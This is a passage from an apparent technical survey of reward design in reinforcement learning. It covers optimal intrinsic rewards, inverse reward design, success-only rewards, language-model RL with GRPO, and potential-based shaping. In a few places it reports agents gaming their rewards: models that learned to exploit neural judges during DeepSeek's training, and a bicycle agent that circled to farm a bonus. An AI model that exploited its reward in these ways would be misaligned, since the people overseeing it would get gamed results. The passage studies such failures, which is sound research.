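Singh and colleagues compared the other candidates with fitness-based rewards, which may give one number for steps on which the agent is not hungry and a lower one for all other steps. Since every life has the same length, the total of such a reward ranks lives exactly as fitness does. Many of the other candidates earned more fitness than the best of these throughout the agent's life, and all of those that did penalised thirst. A simpler fitness-based reward, which gives a positive number for a meal and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that this is because it has no negative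 values. When the agent's table of action values starts near zero, a small negative reward makes each action look worse once the agent has tried it, which pushes the agent towards untried actions.

The winning reward ranks some pairs of policies in the opposite order from fitness. A policy that eats a single meal and then stays hungry and thirsty to the end has a fitness of 1 and a total reward of about −3,750. A policy that stands by the water, drinks whenever it is thirsty and never eats has a fitness of 0, but its total reward is about −1,020 because it is thirsty on only about one step in eleven. Under the fidelity standard, that reversal is an error. In the experiment it did no harm, because the learner settled on neither policy and instead learned to walk back and forth between water and food.

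Fitness peaks at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only penalties in a narrow range around that value beat the best fitness-based reward. Some of the other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for far more of its life but earned less fitness, because they made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough. The queen bonus in the chess example fails in a similar way. A designer who knew that water mattered but guessed at the thirst penalty could easily have ended up with a worse agent than one trained on plain fitness.

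### Boxes that are empty at first

In the second experiment, food is inside two boxes in two corners of the same grid. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it during the half-open step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. The researchers evaluated 54,000 reward functions, in which the reward can depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes.

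They ran the experiment under two conditions. In the constant condition a life lasts 10,000 steps and every closed box has food in it. In the step condition a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so during that time no behaviour can earn any fitness. Singh and colleagues list the rewards that came out on top:

| State of the agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
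|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
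| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions the best reward makes the half-open state better than any other hungry state, so in the step condition the agent gets a relative bonus for opening empty boxes. It spends the first half of its life learning where the boxes are and how to open them, and when food appears it starts eating at nearly its full rate. The best fitness-based reward is −0.01 on every step of that first half, whatever the agent does. An agent trained on it can only start learning at step 10,000 that opening boxes leads to food, and its rate of eating climbs gradually.

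An agent trained on the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close, which takes ten steps on average. An agent trained on the best reward instead ran between the two boxes, which is quicker because the average trip takes fewer than ten steps. Agents trained on some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but had too little time left to eat.

Psychologists would call the box-opening intrinsically motivated, meaning done for its own sake. On the evolutionary account, a reward for opening boxes differs from a reward for eating only in degree, since both activities predict fitness and eating predicts it more closely. Singh and colleagues cite experiments with animals and infants in support of this view. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and children start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little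 chance to learn that it leads to food.

### Why the agent's limits matter

None of this would help an agent that could work out for itself that boxes and water lead to food. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a creature that fully understood how the world works would do better with a simple desire for as many descendants as possible than with any desire for intermediate things such as food.

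Sorg made this into a general condition. Among all possible agents, with no limit on computation or knowledge, one does as well as possible by the designer's objective, and no other reward can improve on it. The best agent the designer can actually build may do worse than this when given the designer's own reward, and a different reward may recover part of the difference. This isn't obvious, because an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others too, so Sorg tested the claim in experiments on agents with several kinds of limits.

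One limit on an agent is how much experience it gets. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, one corner of a grid has an endless supply of worms and another an endless supply of fish. The designer's reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, so a fish is worth 25 worms. But to catch a fish, the agent must pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and, for each lifetime, searched for the best rewards for eating a worm, eating a fish and doing neither. For a fair comparison, he also searched for the best constant to add to the designer's reward. Adding a constant keeps the designer's preferences the same but changes how Q-learning explores.

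The agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it can learn to fish but has too little time left to benefit, so the best reward function gives a high reward for eating worms and penalizes eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function rewards eating fish and heavily penalizes eating worms, which keeps the agent from eating its bait on the way. An agent trained on the designer's own reward does not switch to fishing until its lifetime reaches 40,000 steps, and from then on the agent with the best reward function stays ahead of it by about 450 points, or 450 fish.

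These figures depend on the agent as well as on the world. When Sorg made the agent take more random actions, carrying a worm to the fish became harder, and fishing became worthwhile only at longer lifetimes.

### Limits on planning, memory and models

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested agents that had all the experience they needed and still could not act well. Their first test used a grid of three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears in another corridor. The agent sees the worm, learns a model of how its actions change the world, and uses the model to plan d steps ahead. The worm can be up to eight steps away. If it is more than d steps away, every action has the same predicted value under the designer's reward of 1 per worm, so the agent moves at random.

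The researchers allowed an extra term in the reward, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The term is 0 if the agent took that action there one step ago and 0.99 if it last did so 100 steps ago, so it encourages the agent to visit places it has not been lately. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best weights on the two terms, then ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged 200 such runs.

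At planning depth 0 the reward made no difference, since an agent that doesn't plan ignores it. From depth 8 up, the designer's reward was as good as any. At depths in between, the best reward outperformed the designer's, in some cases by enough that an agent using it to plan d steps ahead matched or beat one planning d + 2 steps ahead with the designer's reward. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other limits on agents, with the largest gain for agents that are neither very limited nor nearly perfect.

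They then took away some of the agent's senses or gave it a wrong model. In the first test, the agent can plan any distance ahead, but it cannot see the worm unless it is standing on it, and it does not remember which corridors it has just searched. In the second, the Dark Room, the agent cannot tell apart two cells in the middle of the grid. In the third, Windy World, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, but the agent's model assumes that the worm's location does not affect the agent's movements. For the last two tests, the researchers used a penalty for visiting places where the agent's predictions were often wrong and a small bonus for trying new actions. The numbers are worms eaten per step.

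| What the agent lacks | Random moves | Designer's reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight of the worm, memory of its search | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153, tracks where it has looked |
| A way to tell two dark cells apart | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903, goes around the dark room |
| A correct model of the wind | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826, goes around the fan |

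The agent trained on the designer's reward (first row) ate almost nothing, far less than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before, so it kept trying the same spot. The reward that led to the most worms eaten had a weight of 0.147 on eating, the designer's only goal, and 0.989 on the term for neglected actions.

In the other two tests, the best weights for one world also worked in the other. Weights tuned in Windy World earned 0.0896 in the Dark Room, which matched weights tuned there to within measurement error, and rounded weights did nearly as well as tuned ones in both worlds. This suggests that a reward can be matched to an agent's weaknesses more than to a particular map, though the evidence comes from only two small grids and one agent design. Because the researchers had built all these worlds to expose the agents' limits, they also ran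 a fifth experiment on Acrobot, a standard task in which a program swings a two-jointed arm until its tip is high enough. The program used Q-learning with a rough approximation of the value table. A reward based on the height of the tip helped at every resolution of that approximation except the coarsest.

These comparisons leave out the work of finding the better reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) included that work by building agents that search for a good reward while they act, and comparing them with ordinary planners that had the same computing time per decision. In a corridor world much like the first one, the agents that searched did better when a decision could take less than about 0.22 milliseconds. With more time, it was better to plan deeper with the original reward, and a planner that looked eleven steps ahead acted optimally. The case for a separate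 reward therefore weakens as the agent's computing time grows, whether or not the search finds the right reward.

### When the designer has the limits

Sorg studied limited agents whose designers have no limits. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead considers an agent that plans well and a designer who makes mistakes. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass. Her reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass works in all her tests. After deployment the robot comes to lava, which she never thought about. Her reward function has no sensible value for lava, so the robot may drive straight into it.

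Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that designers choose rewards by roughly the trained-policy standard, so that a designer is likely to write a given proxy reward to the extent that it leads to behaviour she values in the training environment. In their model a reward is a weighted sum of features of the path, such as its length and the number of grass cells on it. If w* are the weights Alice truly has in mind and w̃ the ones she writes down, then

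P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a path the robot would take in the training environment under w̃, φ(ξ) is the path's list of features, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. With β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best proxy.

The robot uses Bayes' rule with this formula to infer which weights w* are likely given the w̃ it received. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ(ξ) is 0 for every path there. Alice's true weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot is as uncertain about lava after reading her reward as it was before. Her choice is informative about the weight on grass, because that weight affected which paths looked good in training. The robot then samples plausible weights and chooses a path that does well even under the least favourable ones.

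The researchers tried this on small maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the proxy literally often crossed the lava, and one that reasoned about the proxy in this way largely avoided it. In a second version, two sensors always agreed during training but differed on lava, which one of them read as the target. The literal robot was drawn to the lava, and the other went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robots got 50 raw measurements of each cell instead of a label for the type of ground. The robot that reasoned about the proxy still avoided lava when the proxy was a direct function of those measurements. Every method did worse when the proxy instead relied on a classifier trained on the three familiar types.

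A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. The method requires the true objective to be among the weighted sums that the robot considers. A program generated the designer's errors in the experiments, so the results don't show whether people make mistakes in the way the formula assumes.

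Alice's tests produced the kind of false positive for her reward that Gleave and colleagues warned about, and the same error can arise in the optimal reward problem through its distribution P. The thirst penalty was best for grids with food and water in the corners, but the definition does not imply that it would help anywhere else.

### Where the fitness function comes from

Nobody has to get an animal's fitness function right, since fitness is just whatever survives. In the simulations, the researchers wrote the fitness function themselves, which was not hard because it counted worms. An engineer has to write one too, and here the approach relies heavily on Sorg's assumption that designers understand their own preferences. Bratman and colleagues make the same assumption explicit when they contrast the optimal reward problem, in which the person's objective is known from the start, with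 methods that infer a person's reward from behaviour or from answers to questions.

If the fitness function is wrong, a search for the best reward will optimize the wrong objective. In the self-driving car example, where the designer left the shoulder out of the fitness function, the reward with the highest fitness would teach the car to drive on the shoulder if that got it to its destination sooner. A more thorough search would find that reward more reliably.

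The fidelity standard has the same gap, but the trained-policy standard requires less, because a fitness function only has to score complete histories and no learner has to learn from it. It can count worms eaten and leave the search to find the thirst penalty. Inverse reward design acknowledges the gap by treating the true objective as unknown, but its only evidence about that objective is what the designer chose to write and test. If Alice had no opinion about lava, none could be inferred from her reward.

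## Success-only rewards that state the task exactly and fail to train

A reward that copies the designer's score on outcomes fully meets the fidelity standard. Whether the learner improves depends on how soon it reaches an episode that scores above zero and how it uses the episodes that don't.

### Waiting for the first success

On the lock, a Q-learning table initialized to zero stays at zero until random pressing first succeeds, which takes 2ⁿ attempts on average for n presses. Ten presses take 1,024 attempts, and thirty take about 1.07 billion, or twelve days at a thousand attempts per second.

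The first success changes only the entry for the last press, because every earlier press led to a state whose entries were still zero. The entry for the second-to-last press changes the next time the program reaches the last press, which takes another 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average. The entry before that takes another 2ⁿ⁻², and so on back to the first press. The total is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 attempts, or 2,046 for the ten-press lock, and the wait for the first success is about half of it. An algorithm that stores and replays successful attempts can skip most of the other half, but it still has to wait for the first success.

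### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known case outside toy problems is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through a maze of rooms and collects keys and jewels. The reward is the game's score. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down a second ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder before the first key yields any points. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, chooses among 18 actions every four frames in this game, according to *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016).

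On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames and a version of it called Gorila averaged 4.2, while a human expert scored 4,367, according to the survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017). *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C, another standard algorithm, also scored a steady 0 over more than 200 million frames. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), a DQN agent had seen two of the first level's 24 rooms after 50 million frames, while an agent with a bonus for novelty had seen 15.

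Success-only rewards can fail to train a policy partly because random exploration rarely earns them. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) breaks the probability of getting the game's first key into a product of the probabilities of each stage, so the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of exact actions needed. Random play in the game earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

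Random play finds the reward only rarely. Two hundred million frames are 50 million decisions, so if a step means a decision, a purely random player would have earned about a hundred rewards in the time that DQN earned almost none. DQN acts at random on only some of its moves and otherwise chooses the action it currently rates best, which probably took it away from the key. The trained A3C agent tended to choose actions that killed it almost at once. A learner can therefore fail on a faithful reward that random play would sometimes find.

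### Hindsight Experience Replay

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) kept the success-only reward and changed how the learner uses its failures. Their first test resembles the lock. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the program gets −1 per step until the row matches a target row. DQN alone solved this for up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows. The researchers expected any standard algorithm to fail above 40 bits, where there are more than a trillion.

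Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) applies when the learner has a goal as part of its input. After an episode that missed its goal, HER stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with the state where the episode ended as the goal. The second copy is a success, and its reward is correct for that goal. The network learns to reach the rows of bits it happened to reach, and generalises to rows it has never reached. With HER, DQN solved the bit-flipping problem for up to 50 bits.

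The main tests used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. The reward was −1 whenever the object was farther from the target than a fixed tolerance, and 0 otherwise. Without HER, DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous movements, solved none of the three tasks, and adding a bonus for rarely visited states led to some progress only on sliding. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly. For the pick-up task, the researchers had to start half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found that placing some targets on the table also worked.

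Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the success-only reward with distance-based rewards. Some penalised the remaining distance between the object and its target, and others rewarded each reduction in it. DDPG solved none of the tasks with any of these rewards, with or without HER. They give two likely reasons. First, keeping the distance small on average is a different aim from having the object within tolerance at the end. Second, a penalty for moving the box the wrong way can teach a clumsy arm not to touch the box, which they saw happen. Rescaling the rewards, clipping large distances and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object did not help. In *ARCHER* (2018), a later modification of HER, final performance on two different simulated tasks was again lower with a shaped reward than with the other rewards.

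For this learner, the success-only reward was both closer to the designer's objective and better at training a policy. It worked only with HER, and the distance rewards failed to train a policy with or without HER. The result is weak evidence about potential-based shaping, because the distance rewards replaced the success reward, whereas potential-based shaping adds to it.

### The effective horizon

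*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduces a number meant to predict when random exploration will be enough. In a deterministic environment with A actions and episodes of T steps, there are A^T possible action sequences. If only one of them earns a reward, a learner may have to try most of them. Real environments are usually much easier than that, and the effective horizon measures how much easier.

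The definition rests on a simple algorithm. From the current position, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random actions to the end of the episode, and averages the total reward over m repetitions. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, moves on one step and starts again. The whole procedure takes

T² · A^k · m = T² · A^H steps, where H = k + log_A m

Here m is the fewest repetitions that give at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy, and the effective horizon is the smallest H over all choices of k.

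On the lock with k = 1, the correct first button followed by random presses opens the lock with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, and the wrong button never does. The algorithm needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ repetitions to detect the difference, so H is about 1 + (n − 1) = n, the full length of the task. If every correct action instead earns a reward of 1 and a wrong action earns nothing but doesn't end the episode, H stays close to 1 however long the episode is, even if the environment withholds all the reward until the end. H stays low when the better action earns noticeably more on average with random actions after it, so a late reward is not an obstacle in itself.

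Laidlaw and colleagues computed these quantities for 155 deterministic environments, taken from Atari games, procedurally generated games and small grid worlds. In 104 of them, a simple rule is optimal: always take the action that would do best if all later actions were random. PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 environments. The rule was optimal in 80 of those 95, and in 24 of the 60 where PPO failed. The estimate T²A^H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, against 0.24 for the worst-case formula. It also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would succeed.

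Predicting how a change in the reward would affect training time was harder. Across 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, the correlation between the change predicted by the effective horizon and the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure, which considers only a fixed number of steps ahead, had correlations of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. The effective horizon also doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to use what worked in one state in a similar one, and computing it requires a complete table of the environment.

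The definition of the effective horizon also allows exploration that isn't random. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the random actions with those of a policy already trained on human play or a similar task, and report that the measure still predicted the change in training time. With a good enough starting policy, the effective horizon can be short on a task where random actions would almost never succeed.

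### Why right-or-wrong rewards train language models

Language models start from such a policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model that had learned only to continue text from web pages and books. One part of the reward checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran a program against test cases. The other part, with equal weight, checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Nothing in the reward judged the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge it because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. R1-Zero's share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

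The base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model could already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could reward the good ones. A model that produced random characters would almost never write a page of correct algebra.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case. It gives answer i the weight

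Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and then makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. Leaving out the reward for format, a group with one right answer gives that answer a weight of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing. How often that happens depends on the pass rate, the probability that a single attempt is correct.

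| Pass rate on the question | Expected attempts before the first success, counting it | Chance of at least one success in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 14.9% |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (the twenty-press lock) | 1,048,576 | 0.0015% |
| 0% | never | 0% |

At a 30% pass rate almost every group is informative, but at 1% only about one in seven is. R1-Zero's training went through its questions only 1.6 times, so if pass rates had stayed fixed, the model would have learned nothing from most of the 1% questions. But the same network answers every question, so what it learns on questions it can sometimes solve can raise its pass rate on the others. In the Q-learning table for the lock, updating one entry does not change the others.

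The average success rate can hide a group of very hard questions. *POPE* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the model improves on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones, and neither larger batches nor longer training helps. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the starting model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 math training problems. Not all of those problems are out of reach, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time.

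### When the pass rate is close to zero

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The checker was exact and there was no bug, but the model could not do the task at all. The team switched to an easier task and a curriculum of progressively harder tasks, and added a check before each run that some groups contain both successes and failures.

Partial credit is another remedy. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested it on puzzles they wrote in a new programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. A program had to accept or reject robots according to the coloured tape they carried, for example accepting only robots whose tape contained a certain run of colours. A four-billion-parameter model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

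With a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, training made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the fraction of tests passed. This reward is less faithful to the designer's objective, because it gives 0.9 to a program that passes nine tests out of ten, while the objective gives it 0. It got learning started, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. When the researchers switched back to the all-or-nothing reward from that point, the pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. Neither reward did this alone. The all-or-nothing reward made success reliable once the fractional reward had trained the model to succeed occasionally.

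The recipe did not work on a harder family of the same puzzles, where partial credit rose a little but the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with a curriculum that started with easier puzzles. Training first on an intermediate family that, like the target puzzles, involved finding patterns in the tape led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles. Another intermediate family of similar difficulty, which treated the colours as digits of a number, did not help.

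Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a case where rewards for intermediate steps did not help at all. Their task lists the connections of a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asks for the path from the centre to a given end. The model, with 1.5 billion parameters, never got it right. Ordinary training failed, as did three methods designed for rare rewards:

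- VinePPO credits a step of reasoning with the change it makes in the model's chance of finishing correctly, estimated from several continuations. As every continuation failed, every step earned zero.
- Progress rewards estimate the same change with a different model, called a prover. Prakash and Buvanesh used provers that solved the task about 65% and 85% of the time. These gave non-zero credit to 50–60% of steps, but the trained model's output often collapsed into repeated words, perhaps because it worked too differently from the provers.
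- Best-of-N fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right. It produced large negative updates and similar repetition.

All four methods worked on a small version of the graph, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%. On the large one, mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes was enough, with the right-or-wrong reward and the algorithm unchanged. Graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to check two branches and stop. Graphs with branches of only two nodes didn't help either, because the model learned to look the answer up directly. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty.

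These experiments used small models and puzzles with few steps. Chance successes are rarer in tasks that take an AI system hundreds of actions. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task in which it took over 12 million samples to see one success, between the numbers expected for a 23-press and a 24-press lock. The paper's method, which rewards a model for matching points along a line of reasoning, trained models on mathematics problems with pass rates near zero, where rewards for the outcome alone failed completely.

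*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) adds rewards for milestones to the 0-or-1 reward that agents receive at the end of a task in a simulated house or web shop. A program detects the milestones from visible changes, such as picking up an object or reaching a page closer to the product. In *Tev* (2026), researchers at Adobe and the University of California, Los Angeles built 1,170 long tasks, each with its own measure of progress, and report that shaping the reward with that measure made otherwise intractable tasks trainable. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a large comparison in which smaller models did better with staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards.

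### Whose failure it is

A defender of the fidelity standard can accept all these results and blame the learner, which failed to find the best policy even though the success-only reward ranked the policies correctly. On this view, the solution is to improve the learner, because changing the reward might change the task.

The lock example supports the reply more strongly than it first seems to. If the Q-learning table starts at 1 instead of 0 and the program always presses the button with the higher entry, each failed attempt rules out one wrong button, so the program opens a thirty-press lock after at most thirty failures. The other program takes a billion attempts with the same success-only reward.

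This works because a wrong press visibly ends the attempt. A sealed lock accepts all n presses and shows nothing until the last, so the only information is whether the whole sequence was right. No learner can do better than trying sequences one by one, which takes about half a billion attempts on average for thirty presses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove more generally that for any algorithm, there is some environment where it needs about as many attempts as there are sequences to try. When feedback is this limited, a better learner doesn't help, and the designer has to supply more information, through the reward or otherwise.

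So one test is to keep the reward fixed and change the learner. Several results already described do this, and there are others on the game Montezuma's Revenge. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* made the game learnable by starting episodes from states along one recorded playthrough. Go-Explore, the algorithm in *First return, then explore* (2020), returns to places it has reached before and explores from there. It scored over a million points, far above earlier results. But these methods also gave the learner something besides a reward, such as a human's route or, in Prakash and Buvanesh's remedy, easier problems.

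In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) tested three tasks with a simulated robot arm and one maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes on any of the arm tasks, or in 400,000 episodes in the maze. Their learner received only one example of the goal state, such as a block in the left bin, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. They trained it to spend as much time as possible at the goal, which is equivalent, when states are discrete, to maximizing a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

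The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains two networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a possible future state. Training makes the inner product of the two lists large when the future state followed later in the same episode, and small when it comes from elsewhere. The networks can therefore learn which actions lead to which states from every episode, whether or not it reaches the goal. The policy picks actions that make the inner product with the goal's list large.

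The first success came after an average of 3,197 episodes for putting a lid on a box, 9,329 for the bin, 15,895 for inserting a peg and 11,724 for the maze. Before any success, the arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, then to pick it up. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, on a success-only reward, on the same reward with HER, and on a dense reward written for each task. Soft actor-critic rarely reached the goal with any of them, even though the dense reward it collected rose during training.

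This is good evidence that the learner can be the obstacle, but it doesn't fully isolate the learner's effect. A goal state gives the learner more information than a reward of 0, because it shows which part of the world matters. The networks' structure also mattered, since the method worked less well when a single network replaced the two. Liu and colleagues have no theory of why the method explores so effectively, so they can't predict which other tasks it would explore well on. A cleaner comparison would give every learner the same goal information and train each on both the success-only and the dense reward.

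## Shaped rewards that keep the best policy and change the training

Potential-based shaping allows a cleaner comparison because the EPIC and STARC distances between a shaped reward and its original are both 0. If the same learner does better on one than on the other, the difference doesn't come from how the two rewards rank policies.

### Why the addition has to be a potential

Ng and colleagues proved the converse, that an addition that neither has the potential-based form nor merely rescales the reward can spoil the best policy in some environment. Loops show why when γ = 1. Suppose a designer adds a bonus F(s, s′) for each move. If the bonuses around some loop of states add up to a positive number, an agent that can repeat the loop as often as it likes may earn more by circling than by finishing the task. If they add up to a negative number, the bonus can steer the agent away from the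 loop in environments where going round it is the best policy. If the bonuses around every loop add up to 0, all routes between two states collect the same total. The potential Φ(s) can then be defined as the total collected from a fixed starting state to s, which gives F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The safe bonuses are therefore exactly those that add up to 0 around every loop.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered such a loop in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for moving toward the goal. Sorg recounts that the program rode in circles when there was no penalty for moving away from it.

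Suppose the bonus is 1 per metre gained towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away, and the goal is 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000. Riding in a circle 20 metres across takes the bicycle about 20 metres closer and then 20 metres away again, so each lap earns about 20. After about 50 laps, circling has earned as much as the straight ride, and further laps earn more. The usual fix is to subtract 1 for every metre lost. The bonus then equals the change in a potential, defined as minus the distance to the goal, and a full lap earns nothing.

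The converse applies to designers who know nothing about the environment. A designer who knows it well can find other safe rewards, as *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The original reward is 10 for finishing at the goal. A hand-made reward added +1 for the best actions and −1 for the others in five important cells, and Q-learning learned a poor policy. With the discount of 0.95, collecting 1 on every second step for ever is worth about 10, so stepping in and out of one of these cells can be worth as much as reaching the goal. An optimiser then chose new rewards for the same five cells, under the constraint that any best policy for the new reward must also be best for the original. With these rewards, Q-learning learned the task. The resulting reward is easier for people to read than a potential, which changes the reward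 almost everywhere, but computing it requires the best policy for the original task.

### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003) showed that for Q-learning and similar algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different values in the table. To check this, compare two programs. Program A trains on the shaped reward and starts with a table of zeros. Program B trains on the original reward r and starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. After the same step from s to s′, the two programs change their entries by

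A: α [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a)]

B: α [r + γ max Q_B(s′, a′) − Q_B(s, a)]

If Q_B(s, a) = Q_A(s, a) + Φ(s) before the step, substituting this into B's update gives A's update exactly, so the difference between the tables stays at Φ(s) throughout training. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both programs prefer the same actions and, given the same random numbers, make the same choices.

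Wiewiora's result makes it harder to say whether the learner or the reward is to blame. Starting the table at 1 made the thirty-press lock easy without changing the reward. The designer could have produced identical training runs by leaving the table at zero and shaping the reward with a potential of 1 before the end of each attempt and 0 afterwards. The shaped reward would be −1 for a wrong press and 0 for any other, including the press that opens the lock. The same change could therefore be described as a better learner or a better reward.

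Adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends is also a form of shaping, with the potential −c/(1 − γ) in every state. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.01 from every reward is the same as starting the value table at 1. In the Fish-or-Bait world, Sorg added the best constant to the designer's reward before comparing it with other rewards, so the comparison already included this simple kind of shaping. The best reward he found still did better than the designer's.

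The most helpful potential is usually the value of each state under the best policy. The average shaped reward is then 0 for a best action and negative for any other, by the amount that action falls short of the best. A learner that looks only one step ahead can therefore act perfectly. On the lock with γ = 1, every stage has value 1, which gives the −1 penalty for a wrong press. But the designer would have to solve the task first to know these values.

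A rough estimate of the potential can be enough to make training succeed. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* tests this on a line from 0 to 1, where the agent must pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and then carry it past 0.9. The only reward is 10 at the end. The potential came from a simplified version of the task that divided the line into 20 cells. On average over 40 runs, Q-learning failed with the original reward and succeeded with the shaped one. A badly estimated potential can slow training, but it cannot change which policies are best.

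### The lock with two kinds of learner

The simplest shaped reward for the lock uses the potential k/n after k correct presses. Suppose Q-learning starts with all entries at zero, always presses the button with the higher entry and chooses at random when the entries are equal. A correct press raises its entry above zero. A wrong press after at least one correct press lowers its entry below zero, so the program presses the other button next time. A wrong first press has a reward of 0 and leaves its entry at zero, so the program chooses at random again. On average, the program fails once at the first position and half a time at each of the others, or (n + 1)/2 times in all.

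A cruder learner that remembers only the presses that earned a bonus needs two guesses per position on average, or 20 for a ten-press lock and 60 for a thirty-press one. After a correct guess it continues to the next position in the same attempt, so these guesses take about 11 and 31 attempts.

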